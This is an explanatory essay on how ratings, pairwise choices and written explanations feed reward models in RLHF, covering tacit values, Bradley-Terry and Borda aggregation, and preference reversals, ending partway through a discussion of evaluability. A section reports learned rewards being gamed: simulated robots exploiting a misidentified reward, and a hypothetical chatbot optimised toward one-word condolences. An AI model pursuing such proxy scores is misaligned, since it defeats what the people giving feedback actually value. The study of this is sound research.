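# Ratings versus written explanations as ways to capture tacit human values

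## What it means to hold a value one cannot state

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems train them partly on human feedback. People read a system's output and judge it, and training then pushes the system towards output that people judge to be good. They can give their judgment as a score, a choice between two answers, a written comment or a spoken remark. Researchers call drawing out these judgments *elicitation*, and they call the form in which they ask for feedback the *elicitation format*.

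A *tacit value* is one that regularly guides a person's judgments but that they cannot fully state. For example, someone may reliably prefer one way of breaking bad news to another but be unable to say much about why. The format of feedback matters because a choice alone may convey such a value to an AI system, while a written comment may describe it badly or leave it out.

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to a friend whose father has just died, and it drafts two messages. The longer one opens with "I am so deeply sorry for your loss", calls grief a journey, advises the friend to be gentle with herself and offers support "in any way you need". The plainer one reads: "I'm so sorry about your dad. I don't know what to say. I'll ring you tomorrow, and don't pick up if you don't feel like it." The woman immediately prefers the plainer message, but when the chatbot's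 developers ask her why, she can say only that it "sounds human".

That answer is sincere but nearly useless as an instruction to a machine. The plainer reply is shorter and offers no advice, and its writer admits to being at a loss and promises something definite. Any of these features, some mix of them, or something else in the wording could have moved her.

### From a judgment to a trained system

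The developers could have put their question to her in four formats, and each would leave a different record.

| Format | What the person does | What the woman might leave on record |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives one item a number on a fixed scale | 6 out of 7 for the plain reply, 4 for the long one |
| Pairwise choice | Judges which of two items is better | The plain reply beats the long one |
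| Written explanation | Writes in free text why an item is good or bad, or what she wants | "It sounds human" |
| Spoken reflection | Talks while judging, or afterwards when someone asks about the judgment | A recording in which she hesitates, then compares the long reply to a greeting card |

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, describes how developers usually turn such records into a trained system. They start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, have it generate several outputs for the same request, and pay people to compare them. They use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict how good people will find an output and scores it accordingly. Finally, they use those scores to train the language model further, so that it becomes more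 likely to produce the kinds of output that score highly. The woman's judgment reaches the finished system's millions of other users only through the score.

Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Written critiques, he says, provide a richer signal but are harder to collect and rarely used. He adds that the reward model has to produce a single number that reflects honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and whatever the interface encouraged the annotator to choose.

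Researchers in this field often write "preferences" where they mean "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define a value and use preferences as a stand-in. A preference ranks particular options, such as two replies, while a value is a consideration that bears on many rankings. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives the example of someone who puts equality ahead of efficiency when resources are scarce. That value informs her choice between two patients but is distinct from the choice. Feedback records preferences, so the values behind them have to be inferred.

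### Three ways for a value to be tacit

Sometimes a person can recognize a quality but cannot describe it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made such cases famous. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people read the mood in a face but can name the signs only vaguely, and that any description they give of a friend would fit millions of strangers. "Sounds human" is also too vague, since it fits many replies, including some the woman would dislike.

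Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A person has *focal* awareness of what she attends to, here the reply as a whole, and *subsidiary* awareness of the particulars she relies on to attend to it, such as word choice, rhythm and what the writer left unsaid. Polanyi argued that people can describe what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant of what they merely rely on. He thought some of these particulars could still be discovered. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though never the whole knack of coordinating them.

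He also argued that teaching someone what a word for a thing in the world means must at some stage rely on pointing at instances, and that the pupil has to work out the idea from them by her own effort. Ratings and choices are a kind of pointing. A reward model trained on thousands of them has to generalize as the pupil does, and may do so in a way the raters never intended, for instance by scoring condolences higher for being short.

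A value can also influence a person without her noticing. Polanyi held that subsidiary awareness ranges from full consciousness down to levels that no effort of attention can reach. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they picked out the wrong syllables. The woman might likewise be responding to sentence length while talking about warmth. Her choices would pass that influence on to a reward model, but her explanation would not. Her choices would also pass on influences she would regret, such as which reply appeared on the left of the screen.

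A value that someone fails to explain may still be explainable. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of stating it. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using its language. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins holds that the relational and somatic kinds can in principle become explicit, but that the collective kind cannot as far as anyone can foresee. Relational knowledge stays unspoken for shallow reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realizing that the learner needs telling. He adds that all three kinds look and feel alike to the person who has them, and that they mostly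 occur together.

Much of "sounds human" could be relational. If the developers had asked whether the advice in the long reply bothered her, the woman might have said straight away that nobody wants advice two days after a death. So one failed explanation is weak evidence about what a better question would have brought out. Some of it is probably collective, because what counts as a stock phrase depends on what everyone else has been writing lately, and a list of banned phrases would go out of date.

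Both of those cases assume that the value already exists. In the third case it does not, or not yet. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people put an answer together on the spot from whatever the question and its setting bring to mind, rather than reading it off a "master list". He opens the paper with a joke about three baseball umpires and sides with the one who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. A *constructed preference* is one that someone forms in this way, while answering. The woman may never have considered what a machine-drafted condolence ought to be like until she saw two of them.

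If so, asking her can influence her answer. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that when people hold well-defined opinions, careful questioning can bring them out even if nobody has yet put them into words. When people do not know what they want, the procedure may confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or suggest more clarity than they have and so draw out views that are too extreme. If a form asks the woman to rate "empathy" from 1 to 7, she learns from the form what to look for. Slovic quotes colleagues who concluded that survey designers in such cases work as architects rather than archaeologists.

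Ratings of chatbot replies show the same thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where people scored an identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, meaning one formed during the rating, because neutrality can look balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Another person scored the same "Hello" and its friendly answer 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that this person had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. Of 44 such conflicts, they classed 25 as showing no preference, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected the 44 because the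 scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

People's answers may shift even when their underlying values are stable. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people both choose between apartments and rate them. They could explain the preference reversals between the two tasks by assuming that people changed their strategy, or the weight they gave each attribute, while the worth they attached to the attributes stayed the same. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) likewise describes people as building specific preferences from more basic values. The woman may have disliked canned sympathy for decades but formed her verdict on these two replies only minutes ago. A learner meant to capture that dislike has to infer it from the verdict.

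### Testing a format without an answer key

If a person's ratings and written explanation conflict, no record of her values exists to show which is more accurate. Researchers therefore cannot compare either format directly with the values it is meant to capture, so studies use substitutes for those values.

The most common test uses *held-out judgments*, which researchers keep out of training and then compare with the model's predictions. They might collect a hundred choices from the woman, train on eighty and see how many of the other twenty the model predicts correctly. The test is objective and easy to run, but a model can pass it without learning what she values. If the replies she likes happen to be short, a model that has learned only to pick short replies will do well. When the held-out judgments are pairwise choices, a model trained on pairwise choices also has an advantage because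 the format is the same. Lambert calls the accuracy of reward models "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately care about how the trained system behaves.

People's inconsistency limits the test too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. If someone departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model that predicts a single answer for that case can be right at most 80% of the time. Models predicted the unstable participants less accurately, with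 error rates 5 to 16% higher than for the stable ones.

Some researchers instead use stability itself as the test, reasoning that a real value should produce the same answer next week. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Repeating questions is a good way to expose answers that reflect no underlying value, like the three scores for "Hello", but it does not reliably distinguish a value from a habit. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and whose ratings will therefore be consistent but measure the wrong thing. A stability test also penalises people who learn. Keswani and colleagues separate legitimate changes of mind, which an AI system ought to follow, from the effects of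 fatigue and wandering attention, which it ought to ignore. Repeating a question can show that an answer changed, but not which of these caused the change.

Agreement with experts is a sensible measure where a field shares a standard. Bereavement counsellors could judge the two replies, and one could count how often each format leads a model to their verdict. But the woman knows her friend, and this measure would count her as wrong wherever she disagreed with the counsellors. It may also favour formats that use words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared kinds of judgment across seven fields, from mathematics to humour, and found that written criteria reproduced experts' selections best and the votes of large communities worst. A format based on stated reasons would then look better when tested against experts than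 against the public, however well it captured any one person's values.

The remaining substitute is to ask the person. An *endorsed value* is a consideration that the person still accepts as a good reason after reflecting on it. When told what her choices track, the woman might reject word count as a reason but immediately accept the absence of advice. Of the four substitutes, only endorsement gives her a say in which influences count as her values. It can conflict with the first, since an influence she never noticed may predict her choices better than a value she endorses. It is also limited to what someone has managed to describe to her, so she can't endorse a quality that neither she nor the researcher can put into words. Reflection can also construct values. Slovic allows that quite different justifications may be equally legitimate if people have thought them through, so two careful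 conversations with the same woman could produce different endorsed values without either being wrong.

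## How ratings and pairwise choices become a model of someone's values

Suppose the woman with the condolence messages rated the plain reply 6 out of 7 and the long one 4, and chose the plain one when she saw them side by side. Developers train a reward model on judgments like these so that it can score replies she has never seen.

The reward model usually starts as a language model. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, developers add a small final layer that outputs a single number. This number is meaningless until training adjusts the model so that its outputs fit the recorded judgments. What counts as a fit depends on whether those judgments are ratings or pairwise choices.

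### Learning from ratings

With ratings, the model is trained to predict the rating itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did this at Nvidia with ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were. The method is a form of regression, in which training adjusts the model to make the squared differences between its predictions and people's ratings as small as possible. If the model predicts 5 for both of the woman's replies, each prediction is off by 1, and training will push the score of the plain reply up and the score of the long one down.

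When several people rate the same reply, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average of their ratings. For ratings of 2, 6 and 7, it is 5. The predictions can also be read on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues trained their model on ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its predictions mostly stayed within that range. Developers can therefore use such a model to discard every answer with a predicted rating below some threshold.

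People use rating scales differently. A strict colleague might give the plain reply a 3 and the long one a 1. He and the woman agree, since both prefer the plain reply by two points. But if he rates only the plain reply (3) and she rates only the long one (4), the model will learn to score the long reply higher.

Developers can subtract each person's average rating before training, which removes differences in strictness if everyone has rated plenty of comparable items. But this can also remove a real preference, since a person who gives low scores because she dislikes most chatbot prose will look the same as one who is merely strict. Ratings also fail to separate the best items from the rest when many receive the maximum score, as Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity*.

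### Learning from choices

A choice supplies no number to reproduce. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge will pick one item over the other. If the plain reply has score s₁ and the long one s₂, then

P(she picks the plain reply) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

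If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that she chooses the plain reply. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In training, developers look for scores that make her actual choices likely. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the plain reply scores 1 point higher than the long one, the penalty is 0.31 if she picks the plain reply and 1.31 if she picks the long one. Training lowers the penalty by raising the score of the chosen reply and lowering the score of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave her choice a low probability. If the plain reply wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

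The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Someone with a slight but reliable preference for tea over coffee will produce a huge gap, while someone torn between two things they care about deeply may split their choices evenly and produce none. If the woman picks the plain reply every time, a larger gap always fits her choices slightly better, so the score would grow without limit. Developers prevent this by penalizing extreme scores or stopping training early. Lambert says they typically train on the data only once.

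Scores also allow predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If the plain reply scores 1 point higher than the long one, and the long one scores 1 point higher than a third reply, the model predicts that the plain reply will beat the third 88% of the time.

Only the differences between scores affect the model's predictions, though, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the added amount can even differ from one request to the next, so choices between replies to the same request don't make scores comparable across requests. On a standard set of test questions, the best choice-trained model from Wang and colleagues produced scores between about −33.5 and 2.7. A model of this kind can predict which of two condolences the woman would prefer, but not whether she would be willing to send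 either. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a useful approximation".

### How judgments carry a value that nobody stated

The woman doesn't give a reason under either method. The reward model computes its score from the text of a reply, so it can reduce its errors only by learning features of the text that correlate with her judgments. Suppose over a hundred comparisons she tends to pick replies that make a definite offer and reject replies that give advice. A model that adds a point for an offer and subtracts a point for advice will predict her choices well, even though she never mentioned either. In a real reward model, the features have no labels, and they may not correspond to any word she knows.

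Through ratings and pairwise choices, a chatbot could learn what a rater means by "sounds human" even though she can't spell it out.

But training rewards the use of any feature that predicts her judgments, even one she wasn't responding to. Suppose that in every pair she sees, the warmer reply is also the briefer one. The table shows three models that assign different points to the two qualities.

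| Points for warmth | Points for brevity | Chance that a warm, brief reply beats a cold, long one | Chance that a warm, long reply beats a cold, brief one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models make the same predictions about every pair in her data, so they fit it equally well. Their predictions differ completely for a kind of pair she has never judged. Another million choices like those she has already made would not help, because they would fit all three models equally well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that when two features are perfectly correlated, nobody can separate their effects. The same applies to ratings. A different question would help, such as a choice between a warm, long reply and a cold, brief one. Her reasons might help too.

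In practice, features are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlations still cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took a public set of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated the choices of a judge who weighted following instructions at three quarters and truthfulness at one quarter. Because they had set these weights, they could check whether the reward model had learned them.

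They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on new pairs in which the qualities tended to conflict. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5% when the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when the correlation had been 0.9. Guessing would score 50%. On pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test on held-out judgments would barely have revealed the problem. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63, well within the range where they saw harm. With more data, the models in this experiment would eventually learn to distinguish the two qualities, since the correlation was never perfect.

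*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger failures in simulated robots trained on learned rewards. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The researchers used a known reward to choose between pairs of attempts, and a reward model trained on these choices predicted 97.6% of the held-out choices correctly. But in almost all the attempts, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave its highest scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. Robots trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for robots trained on the true reward. In another task, an arm had to reach a target. The reward model was 96.6% accurate, but the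 arm trained on it folded up and spun, and succeeded 10% of the time.

These failures have a common cause. Held-out judgments come from the same pool as the training judgments, but training a robot or chatbot to score highly pushes it towards behaviour that none of those judgments cover. For example, if a model for scoring condolence messages had learned to reward brevity instead of warmth, a chatbot trained on its scores could end up sending bereaved people only the word "Sorry".

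When people's judgments don't determine how a reward model should score an answer, the score may depend on the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

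Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical choices with identical settings. The Llama-based models again ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference shrank as they added data, but it took roughly 100,000 choices to overcome it, and models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed after that many. Single-word answers are a narrow test, but no individual will ever make 100,000 choices, so a model of one person's values may depend a good deal on the language model it started from.

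### How much each answer records

A pairwise choice has two possible answers, so it can record at most 1 bit of information, the amount in one fair coin toss. A rating on a 7-point scale can record at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Someone who reads two replies can therefore provide up to 5.6 bits by rating both, compared with at most 1 bit by choosing between them.

These maximums apply only if every answer is equally likely. If the developers are already 90% sure that she will pick the plain reply, they learn about 0.47 bits on average from her choice. If she only ever uses 5, 6 and 7, each rating carries at most 1.6 bits. Some of the bits in her answers reflect her habits with scales or noise rather than her values. The person who scored the same "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 conveyed almost nothing, even though the scale had room for more than 6 bits per answer.

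Ratings can also miss distinctions that a choice records, because two answers can deserve the same rating even when one is better. Wang and colleagues had people rate two answers to the same request on a 5-point scale and then say which was better, with no option to call a tie. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

A graded choice is a compromise between the two formats. Annotators for Wang and colleagues picked a winner and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which makes six possible answers and up to 2.6 bits of information. Lambert mentions an 8-point version that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which allows up to 3 bits. Developers usually reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, however, which leaves 1 bit.

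It's not clear how much discarding the grades matters. Wang and colleagues kept them by giving more weight to strong preferences in training, and their model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Meta used the grades for Llama 2 by requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences, but Lambert reports that Meta dropped this method for Llama 3 after the improvements diminished at scale.

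### What choices lose about strength of feeling

The loss matters most when people disagree. Imagine a chatbot that drafts condolences for the general public. Version A of a message says the dead man is in a better place, and version B leaves this out. Six people in ten like the phrase a little and would rate A at 6 and B at 5. The other four find it hurtful and would rate A at 1 and B at 6.

Response A includes a phrase that response B leaves out. 60% of people prefer A by 1 point, and the other 40% prefer B by 5. A therefore wins 60% of pairwise choices, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.4 higher than B. But B has the higher average rating, 5.4 compared with 4.0 for A. A chatbot trained on the choices will tend to include the phrase, and one trained on the ratings will tend to leave it out.

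*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example about a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns from their choices to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

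Averaging the ratings would give the better result in both examples, but only by assuming that a 5-point gap reflects the same amount of feeling in everyone. Averaging also gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale, whether they feel strongly or simply rate that way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. With pairwise choices, each person at least gets one vote per comparison.

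The same flattening happens within a single person. The woman may mildly prefer British spelling and strongly dislike canned sympathy, but in both cases the developers see only that she chose one reply over another.

### Pooled choices as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The obvious example is the identity of the person judging, because developers usually pool everyone's choices without names. Hidden context can also exist within one person. The woman may have a close friend in mind on Monday and a distant colleague on Tuesday, but a model that receives only the replies has to give each reply the same score on both days.

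They proved that if developers pool choices in this way, draw the pairs uniformly at random, collect unlimited data and fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This is an eighteenth-century voting rule, and here it amounts to the average probability that an option beats the others.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. If a curt version C is added to the two condolences, the six people who like the religious phrase in A rank the versions A, B, C. The four who find it hurtful rank them B, C, A, because they prefer a curt message to A. B then wins the Borda count, although six of the ten people prefer A.

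| Version | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but the reward model ranks B first. It would have ranked A first if the pool had contained only A and B. The developers changed the result by adding a version that nobody ranks first, even though nobody changed their mind about A and B.

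Here the Borda count agrees with the average rating. The minority ranks A below even C, which roughly indicates how strongly they dislike it, but a different set of drafts could have hidden this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average strength of preference from such choices, even with unlimited data. Regression on ratings can, if the ratings report strength accurately. They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, a model trained on choices will rank the options as their averages do. The model's ranking can differ from the ranking by averages when people disagree much more about some options than about others, as they do about the religious phrase.

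The proof describes an idealized election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work combining voting theory and machine learning, cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless related replies and keeps changing as people judge them. The Borda count is therefore more useful as a warning about pooled choices than as an exact prediction of what a commercial reward model will do.

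The effect appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer. The model trained on the harmlessness choices scored the dangerous answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on the helpfulness choices and 25% for the model trained on both. They also trained a model to output a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where annotators' aims had conflicted. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the rate from 25% to 13% and reduced accuracy about helpfulness by only two percentage points.

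Recording the context is not always enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the aim behind each choice in an augmented version of the same data. When annotators with one aim had judged only one type of prompt, all three models predicted those annotators' choices on the other type with less than 55% accuracy. This is a risk whenever people write their own requests and then judge the answers. Doctors, for instance, ask more technical questions and may also prefer more technical answers.

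Other teams remove disagreement before training. Wang and colleagues discarded the 10% of comparisons on which annotators differed most and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. After this, a standard measure of agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the discarded disagreement was surely due to carelessness. But this kind of cleaning would also remove pairs of condolences on which people disagree for good reasons, so the reward model would learn nothing about them.

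### Finer scales and mixed formats

Much of the loss comes from reducing answers to one bit, so an obvious remedy is to use a finer scale. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, studied how much this helps when estimating a population's views from a small group. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holidays. They then used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict the spread of answers among the other 19.

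The simple method took the proportion of the small group who gave each answer and nudged it towards the overall pattern. The more elaborate method was a neural network that learned from earlier questions how each person's answers related to everyone else's. On a two-point scale, the network needed about 17 people to match what the simple method did with 18. It needed 44% fewer people on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the full 11-point scale.

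Kagrecha and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a harsh rater. Once a model has learned that someone usually gives low scores, it can distinguish a mild complaint from a serious one by how low the score is, and adjust its estimate of everyone else. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show this difference. Differences in how people use the scale, which spoil simple regression, therefore become useful, provided the model has each rater's identity and enough of their other answers.

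The network needs extra people to answer its training questions, which reduces the savings. When Kagrecha and colleagues worked through an example with 10,000 questions and five-point answers, the total number of ratings fell by only about 20%. They also produced the coarser answers by grouping the 11-point ones, so the study does not show how people would have answered a real yes-or-no form. And it measured how well a few people stand in for a crowd, not how well a model captures one person's values.

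Another remedy is to ask for both ratings and pairwise choices. Fageot and colleagues built a statistical model that treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, and estimates that item's score along with the others. Ratings and choices then fit into a single Bradley-Terry-style calculation, where each can correct the scores estimated from the other.

They tested the model on simulated judgments of 100 items. When they picked items and pairs at random and cared equally about all the scores, mixing the formats didn't help, and choices alone did slightly better. Mixing helped once they counted errors about the best items much more heavily and stopped picking at random. They first used ratings, which used less of the budget, to find the promising items, then used the rest of the budget for comparisons among those. In the most favourable run, the weighted correlation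 between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both, and giving either format 10% of the budget was enough.

The division of labour makes sense, as ratings quickly weed out poor replies and choices separate good ones that would all get a 7. The size of the gain is harder to trust, because the budget in that run would have allowed 100,000 ratings, or a thousand for each item, and Fageot and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from the same person.

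Wang and colleagues compared the two formats using real annotators' judgments of the same requests and answers. Their best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and their best model trained only on choices scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and choices afterwards raised the score to 93.7. They conclude that the format does not matter much as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. That may hold for the general quality of chatbot answers, which RewardBench tests, but the result is weaker evidence about values on which people differ, especially since Wang and colleagues had already discarded the comparisons that divided their annotators. Fageot and colleagues also assume in their calculation that a person's ratings and choices reflect the same underlying scores, but real people often rate one item higher and then choose the other.

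## Why the same person's ratings and choices disagree

Ratings and pairwise choices can correct each other only if they measure the same thing. Theories of rational choice assume that they do. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) calls this assumption *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking should put a person's options in the same order. If the woman picks the plain condolence over the long one, she should also rate it higher. Since around 1970, psychologists have found many situations in which people break this rule, often in a predictable direction.

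### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A *preference reversal* occurs when someone favours one option under one way of asking and the other option under another. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced reversals with pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average payoff |
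|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot.

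Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that this happens because people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds and the possible loss. The students' prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while their prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents less. People choosing between two bets have no obvious starting point and can compare the odds and losses directly.

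A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% when the safe bet did. The losses had no such effect on the prices they set. The relative size of the prizes influenced which bet they priced higher but not which one they chose.

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes the standard explanation as *compatibility*, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is measured in the same units as the answer. For example, people can convert a dollar prize into a dollar price more easily than they can convert a probability into one.

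A price is a number given to a single item, but it isn't quite a rating. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices between bets, depended mainly on the probabilities. Their reversals therefore show that a numerical judgment can depend on what the number stands for, but not that a rating on a 7-point scale will conflict with a choice.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money. Each man made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the final, binding round. Eleven of the 14 still chose the safe bet at least once while putting a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among experienced gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

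### Giving the main attribute extra weight

Reversals also occur without gambling. Suppose a patient compares two chatbot answers to a medical question. Answer A gets nine out of ten facts right and takes six minutes to read. Answer B gets eight right and takes two minutes. In a *matching* task, the developers would hide A's reading time and ask how long A could take to read and still be exactly as good as B. If the patient says four minutes, she should prefer B, because A takes six. But if she sees all the figures and has to pick an answer, she may well pick A because accuracy matters most.

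The example is invented, but it shows the *prominence effect*, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. People favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose between options than when they match them. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* explains this by the goal of each task. To choose, people have to tell the options apart, and they give the most important attribute more weight when they do. To match, they have to make the options equal, so they have to work out how much of one attribute makes up for another.

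Ratings seem to fall in between. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people favoured the most important attribute less when rating than when choosing, but more than when matching. If that applies to chatbot answers, one more correct fact would offset more extra reading in a reward model trained on the patient's choices than in one trained on her ratings. The effect doesn't show which exchange rate is really hers. Choosing may make her neglect her time, or matching may make her treat accuracy as something to trade when she would rather not.

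### Judging one option at a time

Ratings and choices usually also differ in how many items the person sees at once. A rater may see only one, while a chooser always sees at least two. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies in which this difference alone changed people's preferences.

One of these studies, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, compared choices with ratings. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% judged the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

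That study changed both the type of answer and the number of options people saw. Hsee isolated the effect of the number of options by always asking for a salary offer. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, and they saw either both candidates or only one.

| Candidate | Programs written in KY | Grade average (out of 5) | Average offer when seen together | Average offer when seen alone |
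|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but they didn't know whether 10 programs was a lot. Hsee calls this difference *evaluability*. People give little weight to an attribute if they can't tell whether its value is good or bad. A second option can give them something to compare it with, so students who saw 70 programs next to 10 gave experience more weight.

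A further experiment tested the explanation by giving some students another way to compare sound quality. Students said how much they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One had better sound, with a distortion figure of 0.003% against 0.01%, and the other held more discs. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). Hsee then told other students the range of distortion figures on the market. These students offered more for the player with better sound, by a similar margin whether they saw one player or both.

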